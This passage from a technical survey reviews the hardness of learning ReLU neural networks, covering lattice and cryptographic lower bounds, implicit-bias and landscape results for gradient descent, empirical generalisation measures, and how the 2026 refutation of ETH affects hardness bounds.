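| 2020 | $\text{poly}(d/\varepsilon) + (k/\varepsilon)^{O(k^2)}$ |
| 2020 | $\text{poly}(dk/\varepsilon) + (k/\varepsilon)^{O(\log^2 k)}$ |
| 2025 | $\text{poly}(d, k) \cdot 2^{\text{poly}(1/\varepsilon)}$ |
| 2026 | $\text{poly}(d, k, 1/\varepsilon)$ |

Two papers reached the last row in October 2026. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time*, consider targets $\sum_i \beta_i \max(0, w_i \cdot x)$ with $\beta_i \ge 0$ and unit vectors $w_i$. Their algorithm has five steps:

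1. Remove the linear part. Since $\max(0,t) = t/2 + |t|/2$, the target is a linear function plus $\frac12\sum_i \beta_i |w_i \cdot x|$. The average of $y\,x$ gives the linear function.
2. Find rough directions. For a random vector $u$, averages of the label times certain polynomials of degree $2p+2$ give an estimate of the matrix $\sum_i \beta_i |w_i \cdot u|^{2p}\, w_i w_i^\top$. If $u$ is twice as correlated with $w_1$ as with the other vectors, then at $2p = 20$ the first term gains a factor of about a million over the others. The matrix's top eigenvector then points almost exactly along $w_1$. Many random choices of $u$ give a list that contains a rough match for every important $w_i$.
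3. Improve each candidate $v$. Keeping a suitable random subset of the examples gives data from another positive sum of ReLUs, whose directions are almost exactly the parts of the $w_i$ perpendicular to $v$. Running step 2 on these data shows which way to move $v$.
4. Discard candidates that are far from every $w_i$, and merge those that are close together, so that at most $k$ remain. Repeat steps 3 and 4, which shrinks the angles by a constant factor each time.
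5. Fit the coefficients by convex regression.

Step 2 needs the output weights to be positive. For the network of 20 alternating units, the matrix is zero whenever $2p + 2$ is below 10. The algorithm uses only correlational queries, so the 2020 lower bounds rule out extending it directly to output weights of both signs. It is still open whether a fully polynomial algorithm exists for such networks without biases.

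This result needs no norm bound, because the error is measured relative to the size of the target and one can rescale the labels before learning. The second paper, *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*, bounds the total output weight by 1 and also covers labels that no positive network fits. The learner's excess error over the noise is at most $Ck^3\log^{9/2}(2k/\varepsilon)$ times the squared distance from the average label to the best network in the class, plus $\varepsilon$, where $C$ is a constant and $k$ is the number of units. For ten units, the $k^3$ factor alone is 1,000.

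### A periodic neuron and a little noise

For networks with biases and output weights of both signs, there is evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn them when the labels contain a little noise. The evidence starts with a single neuron that has a periodic activation, $\cos(2\pi\gamma\, w \cdot x)$, where $w$ is a hidden unit vector and $\gamma$ is the frequency, not a margin. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, showed that on the order of $d\log(\gamma/\beta)$ examples are enough to learn this neuron when every label is accurate to within a small $\beta$. For $d = 100$, $\gamma = 20$ and $\beta = 0.01$, that is about 760 examples, ignoring the constant. Their algorithm takes exponential time. They also proved that, for $\gamma \ge 2\sqrt d$ and any $\beta$ that shrinks polynomially with $d$, a polynomial-time learner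 would give a fast quantum algorithm for approximating short lattice vectors.

Without noise the problem is easy. Each label determines $\gamma\, w \cdot x$ up to its sign and an unknown integer. Any $d+1$ inputs satisfy a linear relation, which gives a relation between known quantities with integer coefficients. The LLL algorithm, a 1982 method for finding short lattice vectors, recovers these coefficients, and solving a linear system then gives $w$. The method tolerates label errors only up to about $e^{-d^3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For $d = 100$ the labels would have to be accurate to more than 400,000 decimal places.

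Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, carried the hardness over to ReLU networks with ordinary Gaussian label noise. They replaced the cosine with a triangle wave of period 1, which rises and falls between $-1/4$ and $1/4$ with slopes $\pm1$. On the interval from $-R$ to $R$, the wave is exactly equal to

$$\max(0, t+R) - \max(0, t-R) + 2\sum_{j=1}^{2R}\Big[\max\big(0, t+R+\tfrac14-j\big) - \max\big(0, t+R+\tfrac34-j\big)\Big],$$

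where $t = \gamma\, w \cdot x$. For $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 2\sqrt d = 20$, $t$ has standard deviation 20. With $R = 100$ the network has 402 units, and it differs from the wave on fewer than one input in a million.

The reduction starts from a continuous version of learning with errors, in which each example pairs a Gaussian $x$ with $z$, the fractional part of $\gamma\, w \cdot x + \text{noise}$. Applying the triangle wave to $z$ gives a label for the network. The wave has period 1, so dropping the whole-number part doesn't change the label, and its slope never exceeds 1, so the noise changes the label by at most its own size. Adding a larger amount of fresh Gaussian noise then hides the original noise almost perfectly. If $z$ were random instead, the label would be unrelated to $x$ and no learner could beat a constant prediction. An efficient learner would therefore distinguish the two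 cases, which is impossible if approximating short lattice vectors to within polynomial factors is hard for quantum computers. The result covers any width that grows faster than $\sqrt{d\log d}$ and rules out efficient learners that do even slightly better than a constant prediction.

The weights are moderate here too. In the example, the absolute values of the output weights sum to 802 and every incoming weight vector has length 20, so the norm is 16,040 without the biases. The Frobenius bound requires about $1.8 \times 10^{15}$ examples to bring the complexity down to 0.01, and including the biases raises this number by a small factor. The number grows polynomially, roughly as $d^3$, but it is far larger than the several hundred examples that seem to be enough for the cosine.

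This result does not cover noise-free labels. Li and colleagues show that, under a stronger lattice assumption, hardness persists when the noise has standard deviation $2^{-d^\eta}$ for any constant $\eta < 1/2$. But an algorithm that tolerates very little noise, such as LLL, might still work on exact labels.

### Two hidden layers and exact labels

With more layers, learning is hard even from exact labels. The proofs convert a hard problem on bits into one on Gaussian inputs, using a method from Daniely and Vardi's 2021 paper on local pseudorandom generators. It works as follows:

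1. For each bit $x_j$, draw the absolute value of a Gaussian variable. Let $z_j$ be this value if the bit is 1 and its negative if the bit is 0. If the bits are uniformly random, $z$ is exactly Gaussian.
2. The network recovers the bits with a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The ramp gives the wrong value when $z_j$ is within $\delta$ of zero.
3. A second function detects these cases. It is 1 when $|z_j| \le \delta$, falls to 0 at $|z_j| = 2\delta$, and stays at 0 beyond that.
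4. The network subtracts the sum of these warnings from the hard function and applies a final ReLU. The hard function never exceeds 1, so the output is 0 whenever some ramp is wrong.

In every case the output equals $\max(0, y - \text{warnings})$, where $y$ is the original label. Anyone who has $y$ and $z$ can compute this without knowing the hidden function. For example, if the bits are $(1, 0)$, the label is 1, the random draws are 0.8 and 0.00015, and $\delta$ is 0.0001, then $z = (0.8, -0.00015)$, the second coordinate's warning is 0.5, and the new label is 0.5.

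With 100 coordinates and this $\delta$, about 1.6% of inputs trigger a warning, and the steepest slope in the warning functions is 10,000. The resulting networks have three hidden layers. If local pseudorandom generators exist, these networks are hard to learn even to a constant squared error of $1/64$.

Chen and colleagues remove one layer. They start from functions that depend on the bits only through a whole-number sum with polynomially many possible values, then use a separate group of units for each value and add the groups' outputs. Starting with parity, which is such a function, they prove that a statistical query learner needs either superpolynomially many queries or a tolerance smaller than any inverse polynomial. Vempala and Wilmes's result does not apply because these networks agree with one another on many inputs.

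For other learners, Chen and colleagues use learning with rounding, a relative of LWE that rounds each answer instead of adding a random error. For example, if $w \cdot x$ is 11 modulo 16 and answers are rounded to the nearest quarter, the label is $3/4$, the rounded value of $11/16$. A polynomial-time learner for networks with two hidden layers would solve this problem in quasi-polynomial time.

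The weights in this construction are polynomial in the dimension but very large. The groups of units are slightly too large to be polynomial in the number of relevant inputs, so the proof pads the input with irrelevant coordinates to a dimension $D$. It then sets $\delta = D^{-10}$, which requires weights of order at least $D^{10}$. The final network is zero unless some coordinate falls in a narrow strip, which happens for at most a fraction $D^{-9}$ of inputs. At $D = 100$, the weights exceed $10^{20}$ and at most one label in $10^{18}$ is nonzero. So a learner that always answers 0 has a tiny squared error, and the theorem shows only that reducing it to a still smaller inverse polynomial is hard. The norm guarantee requires at least $D^{20}$ examples, which is polynomial but impractical. The three-layer result therefore answers the objection about extreme weights much better.

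Neither result is specific to Gaussian inputs. The two-layer proof works for any distribution with independent, symmetric coordinates that do not concentrate too heavily around single values. Chen and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, networks of some constant depth remain hard to learn even when the learner may ask for the label of any input. But with one hidden layer, such queries allow learning in time polynomial in the dimension, the number of units, the accuracy and the size of the weights. The algorithm for deep ReLU networks whose running time is a fixed polynomial in $d$ does not contradict these results, because it requires networks without biases and takes time exponential in the network's size.

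### Random and perturbed weights

The hardness does not seem to depend on carefully chosen weights that training would never produce. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (Daniely and Vardi, 2020) studies networks that add up about $(\log d)^2$ ReLUs and clip the sum to the range from 0 to 1. The hidden weights are drawn independently from a normal, uniform or $\pm1$ distribution, and all output weights are 1. If random $K$-SAT formulas are hard to refute, no efficient algorithm learns most of these networks to a squared error of $1/10$ under every input distribution. The typical norm times the input length is about $d^{1/2+\epsilon}$ for a small constant $\epsilon$, up to logarithms, so the norm guarantee needs only slightly more than $d$ examples, up to constants and logarithms.

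In this theorem, the adversary may choose the inputs after seeing the weights. *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for random networks, but fixes the input distribution before drawing the weights.

Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, give the adversary slightly less control over the weights. The adversary picks a network, then random noise of standard deviation $\tau$ is added to every weight and bias, and the learner may take time polynomial in $1/\tau$. Depth-3 networks that also have a ReLU at the output remain hard to learn on Gaussian inputs if local pseudorandom generators exist.

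At depth 2, perturbing the weights does help on Gaussian inputs. Awasthi and co-authors gave a polynomial-time algorithm in 2021 for networks with non-degenerate weight matrices, which roughly means that no hidden unit's weight vector is close to a combination of the others. Small random noise makes almost any weight matrix non-degenerate. But Daniely and colleagues show that depth-2 networks with perturbed weights are hard to learn when the inputs are random bits plus Gaussian noise. For depth 2, the results combine as follows:

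| Inputs | Arbitrary weights | Perturbed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random bits plus Gaussian noise | Hard | Hard |
| Gaussian | Hard with slight label noise | Polynomial time |

Perturbing the inputs does not, in general, remove the difficulty of learning from noisy labels either. Smoothed agnostic learning relaxes agnostic learning by asking the learner to match only the error that the best halfspace has after a small random perturbation of the inputs. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning* (2026) gives the first statistical query lower bounds for this problem.

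### Data on a low-dimensional surface

Natural data may also be easier to learn from because, according to the manifold hypothesis, high-dimensional data lie on or near a smooth surface of low dimension. Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, asked whether this structure is enough to make networks with polynomially bounded weights learnable.

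The reach of a surface measures how sharply it bends. It is the largest distance within which every nearby point has a unique closest point on the surface, so a circle of radius 5 has reach 5. The inputs lie in a cube with sides of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, whose diagonal is $\sqrt d$. If the required reach grows more slowly than $\sqrt d$, a smooth one-dimensional curve can still pass near exponentially many corners of the cube. The corners represent bit strings, so the hardness results for bits carry over, and low dimension and gentle curvature don't guarantee efficient learning, even for networks with one hidden layer.

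Learning becomes easy if the surface is also small enough for polynomially many examples to cover it, because the learner can then predict the label of the nearest training example. Suppose the network's output changes by at most 10 per unit of distance and the allowed error is 0.1. Every input then needs a training example within a distance of 0.01. A two-dimensional surface of area 100 has about a million patches of that size, so a few million examples are likely to cover nearly all of it. A ten-dimensional surface of volume 100 has about $10^{22}$ such patches.

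For inputs on a surface of fixed dimension and a network of fixed depth, the running time is polynomial in $d$, the weight bound and $1/\varepsilon$. This is one of the few cases in which a norm bound, which limits how quickly the output can change, improves the running time as well as the sample size. Kiani and colleagues suspect that real data fall between the two regimes, because the dimension of image data appears to vary from place to place. They leave open whether networks are learnable on such data.

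## Networks trained by gradient descent

If the lattice assumptions hold, no efficient algorithm can learn every network of moderate norm. This is consistent with gradient descent training useful networks in practice, because the result only implies that some targets are hard to learn. Explaining why training works therefore requires identifying a property that distinguishes practical tasks from the hard targets.

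### Size and norm

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, trained two-layer ReLU networks of increasing width on 50,000 MNIST images and 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, all shrunk to 100 pixels. They used no weight decay or other explicit regularisation. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to fit every training image, but the test error kept falling as the networks grew wider. It should have risen if the number of weights controlled capacity.

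Wider networks might do better because they can represent the true labels more closely. To rule this out, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a tiny network, with 4 hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and changed every label to match its predictions. A network of that size could then represent the labels exactly, but on training sets of 2,000 images the test error still fell as the width grew, and it also fell when they randomised 5% of the labels. In the original experiment, an optimiser that uses the whole training set at each step behaved almost identically, so the randomness of stochastic gradient descent is probably not the cause.

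They concluded that the optimiser must favour networks that are simple in some other sense, perhaps because they have a small norm. The experiments are good evidence that size is not the relevant measure, but only indirect evidence that norm is.

Neyshabur and colleagues argued for the role of norm by analogy with linear networks. If the ReLUs are replaced by linear units, the network multiplies its input by a matrix. Limiting the number of hidden units limits the rank of this matrix, and finding the best low-rank matrix is intractable for most losses. Limiting the sum of squared weights instead limits the matrix's trace norm (the sum of its singular values), which gives a convex and tractable problem. They suggested that small norm might likewise explain why ReLU networks both generalise and train easily.

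The analogy fails when one builds the network one unit at a time. The best linear unit to add comes from the top singular vector of a matrix, which is quick to compute, but there is no similarly quick way to find the best ReLU. The same three researchers published their hardness result for two-layer networks of bounded norm the following year. So a small norm can explain why a network needs little data, but not why training is fast.

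### Drifting towards a larger margin

With the logistic loss, gradient descent on separable data makes the weights grow forever, so the relevant quantity is the margin relative to the norm. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study networks whose output grows by a factor of $c^L$ when all weights grow by a factor of $c$. ReLU networks with $L$ layers and no biases have this property. The normalised margin is

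$$\bar\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_i\, y_i f_\theta(x_i)}{\|\theta\|_2^L},$$

where $\theta$ holds all the weights. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The loss has an exponential tail, as the exponential, logistic and cross-entropy losses do. For the exponential loss, write $\mathcal{L} = \sum_i e^{-y_i f_\theta(x_i)}$.
- At some point in training $\mathcal{L}$ falls below 1. A misclassified example contributes at least 1, so the network must already classify every training example correctly.
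- The steps are infinitesimally small (gradient flow). For ordinary gradient descent, the learning rate must be small and the network's output must be a twice differentiable function of the weights, which excludes ReLUs.

From that point on, the smoothed margin $\ln(1/\mathcal{L})/\|\theta\|_2^L$ never decreases. Lyu and Li split the motion of the weights into changes in length and changes in direction, and show that the smoothed margin rises whenever the direction changes. As training continues, the direction of the weights approaches Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) points, which satisfy the first-order conditions for maximising the normalised margin.

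The smoothed margin is smaller than the true margin by at most a fraction $\ln m/\ln(1/\mathcal{L})$ of the smoothed margin. For 60,000 examples, reducing this fraction to 10% requires a loss of about $10^{-48}$. At a constant learning rate the loss falls only slightly faster than $1/t$, so this takes more than $10^{40}$ steps, ignoring constants. In Lyu and Li's experiment with a convolutional network on MNIST, the normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data and still growing. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the loss dropped below $10^{-800}$ and the margin reached 0.0012.

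### Why the largest margin may be out of reach

A KKT point need not have the largest margin. One example is a network of two ReLUs without biases, trained on two inputs of length 1 that are 100° apart and both labelled positive. If each unit starts out pointing at a different input and has a positive output weight, it outputs zero on the other input, so training lengthens its weight vector without turning it. If the weight vectors start with equal lengths, the network approaches a normalised margin of 0.25. A single unit pointing halfway between the inputs would reach 0.32.

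If the initial units point in every direction, some unit starts close to the halfway point. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, use this idea to prove that gradient flow reaches the largest possible margin over all two-layer networks, measured relative to the norm that weight decay penalises. The theorem requires a smooth activation, such as the squared ReLU, and infinitely many units whose initial directions cover the whole sphere. For ordinary ReLUs, they prove a version with an extra condition that they consider too strong. They also assume, but could not prove, that the distribution of the units' directions and the relative weight of each example in the gradient converge.

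The theorem gives no running time, even for infinite width. Covering the sphere also takes a great many units in high dimension. In 100 dimensions, fewer than one random unit in $10^{16}$ lies within 45° of a given direction. Training can turn units towards better directions, so a finite network may need far fewer, but the known estimates of the gap between it and the infinite network grow exponentially with training time. Chizat and Bach prove a convergence rate of about $\log t/\sqrt t$ when the units' directions stay fixed, but such a network may need exponentially many units.

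Under the lattice assumptions, no polynomial-time method can always find a network whose normalised margin is within a polynomial factor of the best. By the margin bound, such a network would generalise from polynomially many examples. The method would therefore learn intersections of halfspaces, since networks of polynomial norm can compute them. The lattice assumptions imply that no polynomial-time method can learn these intersections.

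### No bad minima, but still hard

Furman and colleagues showed in September 2026 that learning can remain hard even when there are no poor local minima for gradient descent to get stuck in.

Gradient descent that uses gradients averaged over the whole distribution, with limited precision, cannot learn the class of ReLU networks of width proportional to the number of inputs $n$ in polynomially many steps. These networks can compute every parity of $n$ bits, and no efficient statistical query learner can learn the class of parities. For $n = 100$, a network with 100 hidden units has 10,201 weights including biases. If each entry of the gradient is at most 1 in size and accurate only to within 0.001, the counting argument for parities implies that some target requires about $10^{20}$ steps. The result shows only that some targets are hard to learn, not that most are.

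Furman and colleagues prove that, in tree tensor networks, local minima of smallest norm are global. The theorem assumes that the network can represent the target exactly and that the loss is the squared error averaged over all inputs. Even without the norm condition, every point that does not compute the target has a path to lower loss along which the loss never rises. They also show that relaxing the assumptions can allow bad local minima, which some ordinary nonlinear networks are known to have. So the theorem does not show that ReLU networks have a benign loss landscape.

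A small example shows how a landscape without bad minima can still defeat gradient descent. Consider the loss

$$\tfrac12\,(1 - u_1u_2\cdots u_{100})^2.$$

The only critical points of the loss are global minima, where the product of the $u_i$ is 1, and points where at least two of the $u_i$ are zero. Near any of the latter, a small change can make the product positive and lower the loss, so none of them is a local minimum. But if every $u_i$ starts at 0.1, each entry of the gradient initially has size about $10^{-99}$, and gradient flow takes time about $10^{96}$ to escape.

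Starting every $u_i$ at 1 would solve this toy problem immediately. The same approach is not available for learning parity, because good starting weights depend on which bits are relevant, which the learner does not know. Furman and colleagues prove that in tree tensor networks, every critical point that is not a global minimum uses less than the network's full capacity, like a network that has learned only part of its target. They conjecture that very flat saddles of this kind are a more general source of hardness, but they have proved their existence only in the case of parity.

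### Measuring trained networks

Chiyuan Zhang and co-authors showed in 2017 that standard image classifiers can easily fit training images with random labels. With ten equally likely classes, any predictor then errs on 90% of new images. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples must allow for this case, so it cannot explain why the same network does well with the true labels. The experiment also shows that a wide network can reach zero training error without difficulty, which leaves open why the fit it finds works on new data.

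A norm bound could avoid this objection if random labels required larger weights. Jiang and co-authors (2019) tested this kind of explanation by computing more than 40 measures on over 10,000 trained networks. They scored each measure by how well its ordering of the networks matched the ordering by generalisation gap, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* that two measures combining a norm with sharpness (how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly) scored 0.360 and 0.398. These scores are equivalent to ordering about 70% of pairs of networks correctly, where guessing would get 50%. Removing the norm barely changed them. According to *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026), the product of the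 layers' spectral norms also correlated only weakly with the gap.

Dziugaite and co-authors made another large comparison in 2020. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, conclude from the two studies that no single measure explains generalisation under every change to training. They then tested the path norm by training a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on between 100 and 50,000 images of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset:

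| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm | As the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum, 0.01 | Starts near $10^5$ | Falls steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | Near 0.1 | Does not move in one direction |
| Adam, 0.001 | Starts near $10^5$ to $10^6$ | Falls by a factor of about 10,000 |

The test error barely changed between the three. Dividing the path norm by the margin did not remove the instability. The path norm also did not reliably detect random labels, since changing Adam's learning rate tenfold changed whether the norm rose or fell as more labels were corrupted. Zhang and Louis had more success with a bound based on the probability that random weights produce a function that fits the training data. It ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty. But it ignores the optimiser, so it cannot show what training contributes.

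Cheng and colleagues compared pairs of measures, one for sharpness and one for complexity. If one network scores lower than another on both, its generalisation gap should be smaller. The table gives the percentage of such comparisons that came out the wrong way round, using the same sharpness measure throughout:

| Complexity measure | ResNet18 | ResNet18 without batch normalisation | Four architectures pooled |
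|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of all weights | 3.0% | 3.4% | 29.9% |
| Path norm | 8.6% | 5.1% | 36.8% |
| Product of spectral norms | 14.0% | 4.4% | 28.2% |
| Norm of the outputs | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.1% |

The weight-based norms work fairly well within one architecture and much worse across several. The last measure depends only on the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs. Some of its success may follow from defining the gap as a difference in loss, because a confident wrong answer adds more to the loss when the outputs are large. It also fails in some cases, with 31.3% of the comparisons wrong for WideResNet, another convolutional network, trained without batch normalisation.

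### Language models

Norm-based bounds for Transformers, the architecture behind language models, can grow exponentially with depth. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, derive a bound that can measure each weight matrix by its rank, its Frobenius norm or something in between, chosen after training. They computed the leading factors for published versions of BERT, a language model from 2018. Rank gave the smallest value for every matrix in every version, partly because BERT's design limits its attention matrices to a rank of at most 64. The resulting factor grew more slowly with depth and width than the norm-based one. Sakai and Imaizumi expect the full bounds to be vacuous at this scale, so the comparison concerns only growth rates.

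The non-vacuous bounds for large language models are based on description length instead. The counting bound treats a model that takes $K$ bits to describe as one of $2^K$ possible models. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the $m$ examples are independent, the gap between training and true loss is at most about $\sqrt{K\ln 2/(2m)}$. For a billion parameters and 20 billion examples, this is 0.26 at 4 bits per parameter and 0.13 at 1 bit. Early bounds of this kind required compressing models more than 100-fold, which, according to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), crippled the models' performance.

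*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in about 1 bit per parameter by encoding how to train it instead of listing its weights. A student model generates candidate training text from a shared random seed. A teacher model, trained on real data, selects which candidates the student learns from, and the code records only the selections. A selection takes very few bits when the student's predictions are close to the teacher's. The resulting bounds are the tightest so far for models with billions of parameters, and they improve as models and their training data grow together. At equal loss, larger models also had shorter descriptions. The guarantee applies to the student, which approximates the teacher, and not to the teacher itself.

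### What practical tasks have in common

The random-label experiments suggest that the data matter most, because the same networks generalise with true labels and cannot with random ones. The hardness results also suggest this. Furman and colleagues argue that no explanation can be right if it applies to every target a network can represent, since some of those targets are parities. Practical targets must therefore be special, but this argument does not show what makes them special.

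One proposal is that gradient descent can learn practical targets in stages. Abbe and co-authors measure the size of a stage by the number of new relevant bits that a learner must discover at once. With bits of $\pm1$, a learner can find the variables in $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ one at a time, because $x_1$ alone correlates with the output. The parity $x_1x_2x_3$ gives no such signal until the learner has found all three. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz study targets built from a tree of logic gates, and identify correlations between the individual gates and the label as the difference between learnable targets and parities. These theories cover particular families of functions and do not establish that images or text have the same structure.

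Structure in the data can also produce a large margin. Chizat and Bach prove that if a few directions separate the classes, the largest margin does not shrink exponentially as irrelevant coordinates are added. They tested the idea on points in nine small disks in a plane, gave each disk a random label, and added coordinates of noise. Networks with 1,000 hidden units had a lower test error when both layers were trained than when only the output layer was trained, which amounts to a kernel method. The experiment supports the idea better than their bound does. Ignoring constants, the bound's main term for 15 coordinates needs about 3 billion examples to fall to 0.1, and the experiments used a few hundred.

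Gradient descent can struggle to learn a target even when a network with small norm and large margin computes it, as with sparse parities. The measurements on trained networks suggest that norm is also an unreliable predictor of generalisation, at least across different architectures or optimisers. Description length predicts it better in those comparisons. But gradient descent can also struggle with targets that have short descriptions, such as a parity of 5 bits among 100, which takes only 27 bits to specify.

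## What remains when a hardness assumption is refuted

Refuting an assumption removes a reason to believe that a class is hard to learn, but it does not provide a learning algorithm. Researchers have refuted assumptions behind these hardness results twice, in 2015 and in October 2026. They have since derived most of the affected bounds from weaker assumptions, though the derived bounds are usually slightly weaker.

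### Random constraints

In 2014 Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz extended the hardness assumption for random $K$-SAT from ORs to other constraints on $K$ literals. They assumed that the more literals one must fix to guarantee that a constraint fails, the more random constraints an efficient algorithm needs to recognise an instance as unsatisfiable, with the exponent of $n$ growing without limit. This implied that intersections of halfspaces are hard to learn if the number of halfspaces grows with $d$, however slowly.

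The measure can be a poor guide to difficulty. Suppose each constraint has 20 literals and requires at least 15 of them to be true, so that it is certain to fail only once six are false. In a random instance with $n$ variables and $n$ constraints, each variable appears about 20 times, with random signs. Satisfying every constraint would take at least $10n$ more true literals than false ones. But setting a variable to its better value gives a surplus of only about 3.5 true literals on average, or $3.5n$ in total, so simple counting shows that no assignment works.

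Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer found a better measure of how hard random instances are to refute. It is the smallest $t \ge 2$ for which no distribution over a constraint's satisfying patterns looks uniform on every set of $t$ literals. Their algorithm refutes random instances with slightly more than $n^{t/2}$ constraints. For some constraints, $t$ is small although the 2014 measure is large, so the strong assumption is false.

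Random $K$-SAT survives this attack. Every pattern with an odd number of true literals satisfies an OR, and a random such pattern is uniform on any $K-1$ literals. The algorithm therefore needs about $n^{K/2}$ clauses, and the exponent still grows with $K$. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz used this weaker assumption instead. Because a random OR is usually true, their proof has to group clauses together, so it needs more than $\log d$ halfspaces instead of any number that grows with $d$.

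### The algorithm that refuted ETH

OpenAI released its refutation of ETH on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic followed with its own within a day. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a formula with $n$ variables and any fixed clause length in time

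$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains where the square root comes from. Anthropic's algorithm turns counting into a sum over a network of $K$ nodes. Every pair of nodes shares a string of bits, and each node has a table that assigns a number to every setting of its bits. For each setting of all the bits, the nodes' numbers are multiplied, and the sum adds up these products. With three nodes, this is the trace of a product of three matrices. With $S$ bits in total, trying every setting takes $2^S$ steps.

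The algorithm rewrites the condition that nodes agree on their shared bits as a signed sum of terms, each easy to evaluate in its own order. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process on the merged network. Each level squares the number of nodes and divides the exponent by $\sqrt2$. After $j$ levels there are about $K = 2^{2^j}$ nodes, and the exponent is $S/2^{j/2} = S/\sqrt{\log_2 K}$.

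The algorithm has no practical use. Majdoddin calculates that, for formulas with as many clauses as variables, the original bound beats earlier algorithms only above $2^{33{,}858}$ clauses. Improvements to the analysis and the recursion lower this to about $2^{420}$. For general formulas the estimate is still $2^{8.6 \times 10^9}$ variables. Simpler proofs soon followed. In *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Cook (2026) reports an 18-page elementary proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

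Refuting ETH also refutes two stronger assumptions. SETH is the assumption that $k$-SAT takes time close to $2^n$ when $k$ is large. Gap-ETH is the assumption that it takes exponential time even to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment violates a constant fraction of the clauses. Any algorithm that decides 3-SAT also makes this distinction.

### A weaker hypothesis

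The new algorithm reduces the exponent by a factor of only about $\sqrt{\log n}/\log\log n$, which grows more slowly than any positive power of $n$. For $n = 2^{10{,}000}$, ignoring constants, this factor is about 7.5. An algorithm with exponent $n^{0.99}$ would reduce the exponent by a factor of $2^{100}$.

This does not rule out the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. It states that, for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$, no algorithm running in time $2^{N^{1-\varepsilon}}$ decides whether a formula of length $N$, written as an AND of clauses, is satisfiable. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proves that SH is equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes time $2^{n^{1-o(1)}}$.

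The proof is difficult because a 3-SAT formula can have on the order of $n^3$ clauses, so its length may be much greater than $n$. Brunner and colleagues split the formula into $2^{O(n^{1-\delta})}$ formulas with about $n^{1+C\delta}$ clauses each, where $C$ is a constant and $\delta$ is adjustable. Suppose $C = 2$ and some algorithm solves formulas of length $N$ in time $2^{N^{0.9}}$. With $\delta = 0.05$, there are about $2^{n^{0.95}}$ formulas, and each takes time about $2^{n^{0.99}}$. The total time is still below $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for a small $\varepsilon$, contradicting the 3-SAT version.

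They also give a rule for converting lower bounds under ETH into lower bounds under SH. If a polynomial-time reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with $s$ variables and clauses into a problem of size about $s^b$, then SH rules out algorithms for that problem that run in time $2^{N^{1/b-\varepsilon}}$ on size $N$. Under ETH, the same reduction would have ruled out time $2^{o(N^{1/b})}$. The conversion loses logarithmic factors in the exponent but keeps the power $1/b$ up to $\varepsilon$.

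There is some evidence that the new method will not also refute SH. Majdoddin proves that a family of algorithms resembling Anthropic's cannot reach a running time of $2^{n^{1-c}}$ for any constant $c > 0$. An algorithm outside that family could still reach such a running time.

### Bound by bound

The table shows what happens to the bounds that relied on ETH or a similar assumption. Entries marked "inferred" apply Brunner and colleagues' rule to theorems that their paper does not discuss.

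| Result for proper learners | Original assumption | Support now |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy halfspace within a constant factor: $2^{(1/\gamma)^{2-o(1)}}$ | Randomised ETH | Randomised SH gives the same bound (inferred) |
| Robust halfspace: no $2^{o(1/\gamma^2)}$ | Gap-ETH | Only the bound above (inferred) |
| Noisy halfspace with $\alpha = 1$: no $f(1/\gamma)\cdot\text{poly}(d, 1/\varepsilon)$ | Hardness of finding $k$-cliques | Unchanged |
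| One ReLU: exponent of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ | Exponential hardness of densest subgraph | None known (inferred) |
| Intersections of halfspaces with a margin | ETH | Slightly weaker bound under SH, if the reduction is polynomial (inferred) |

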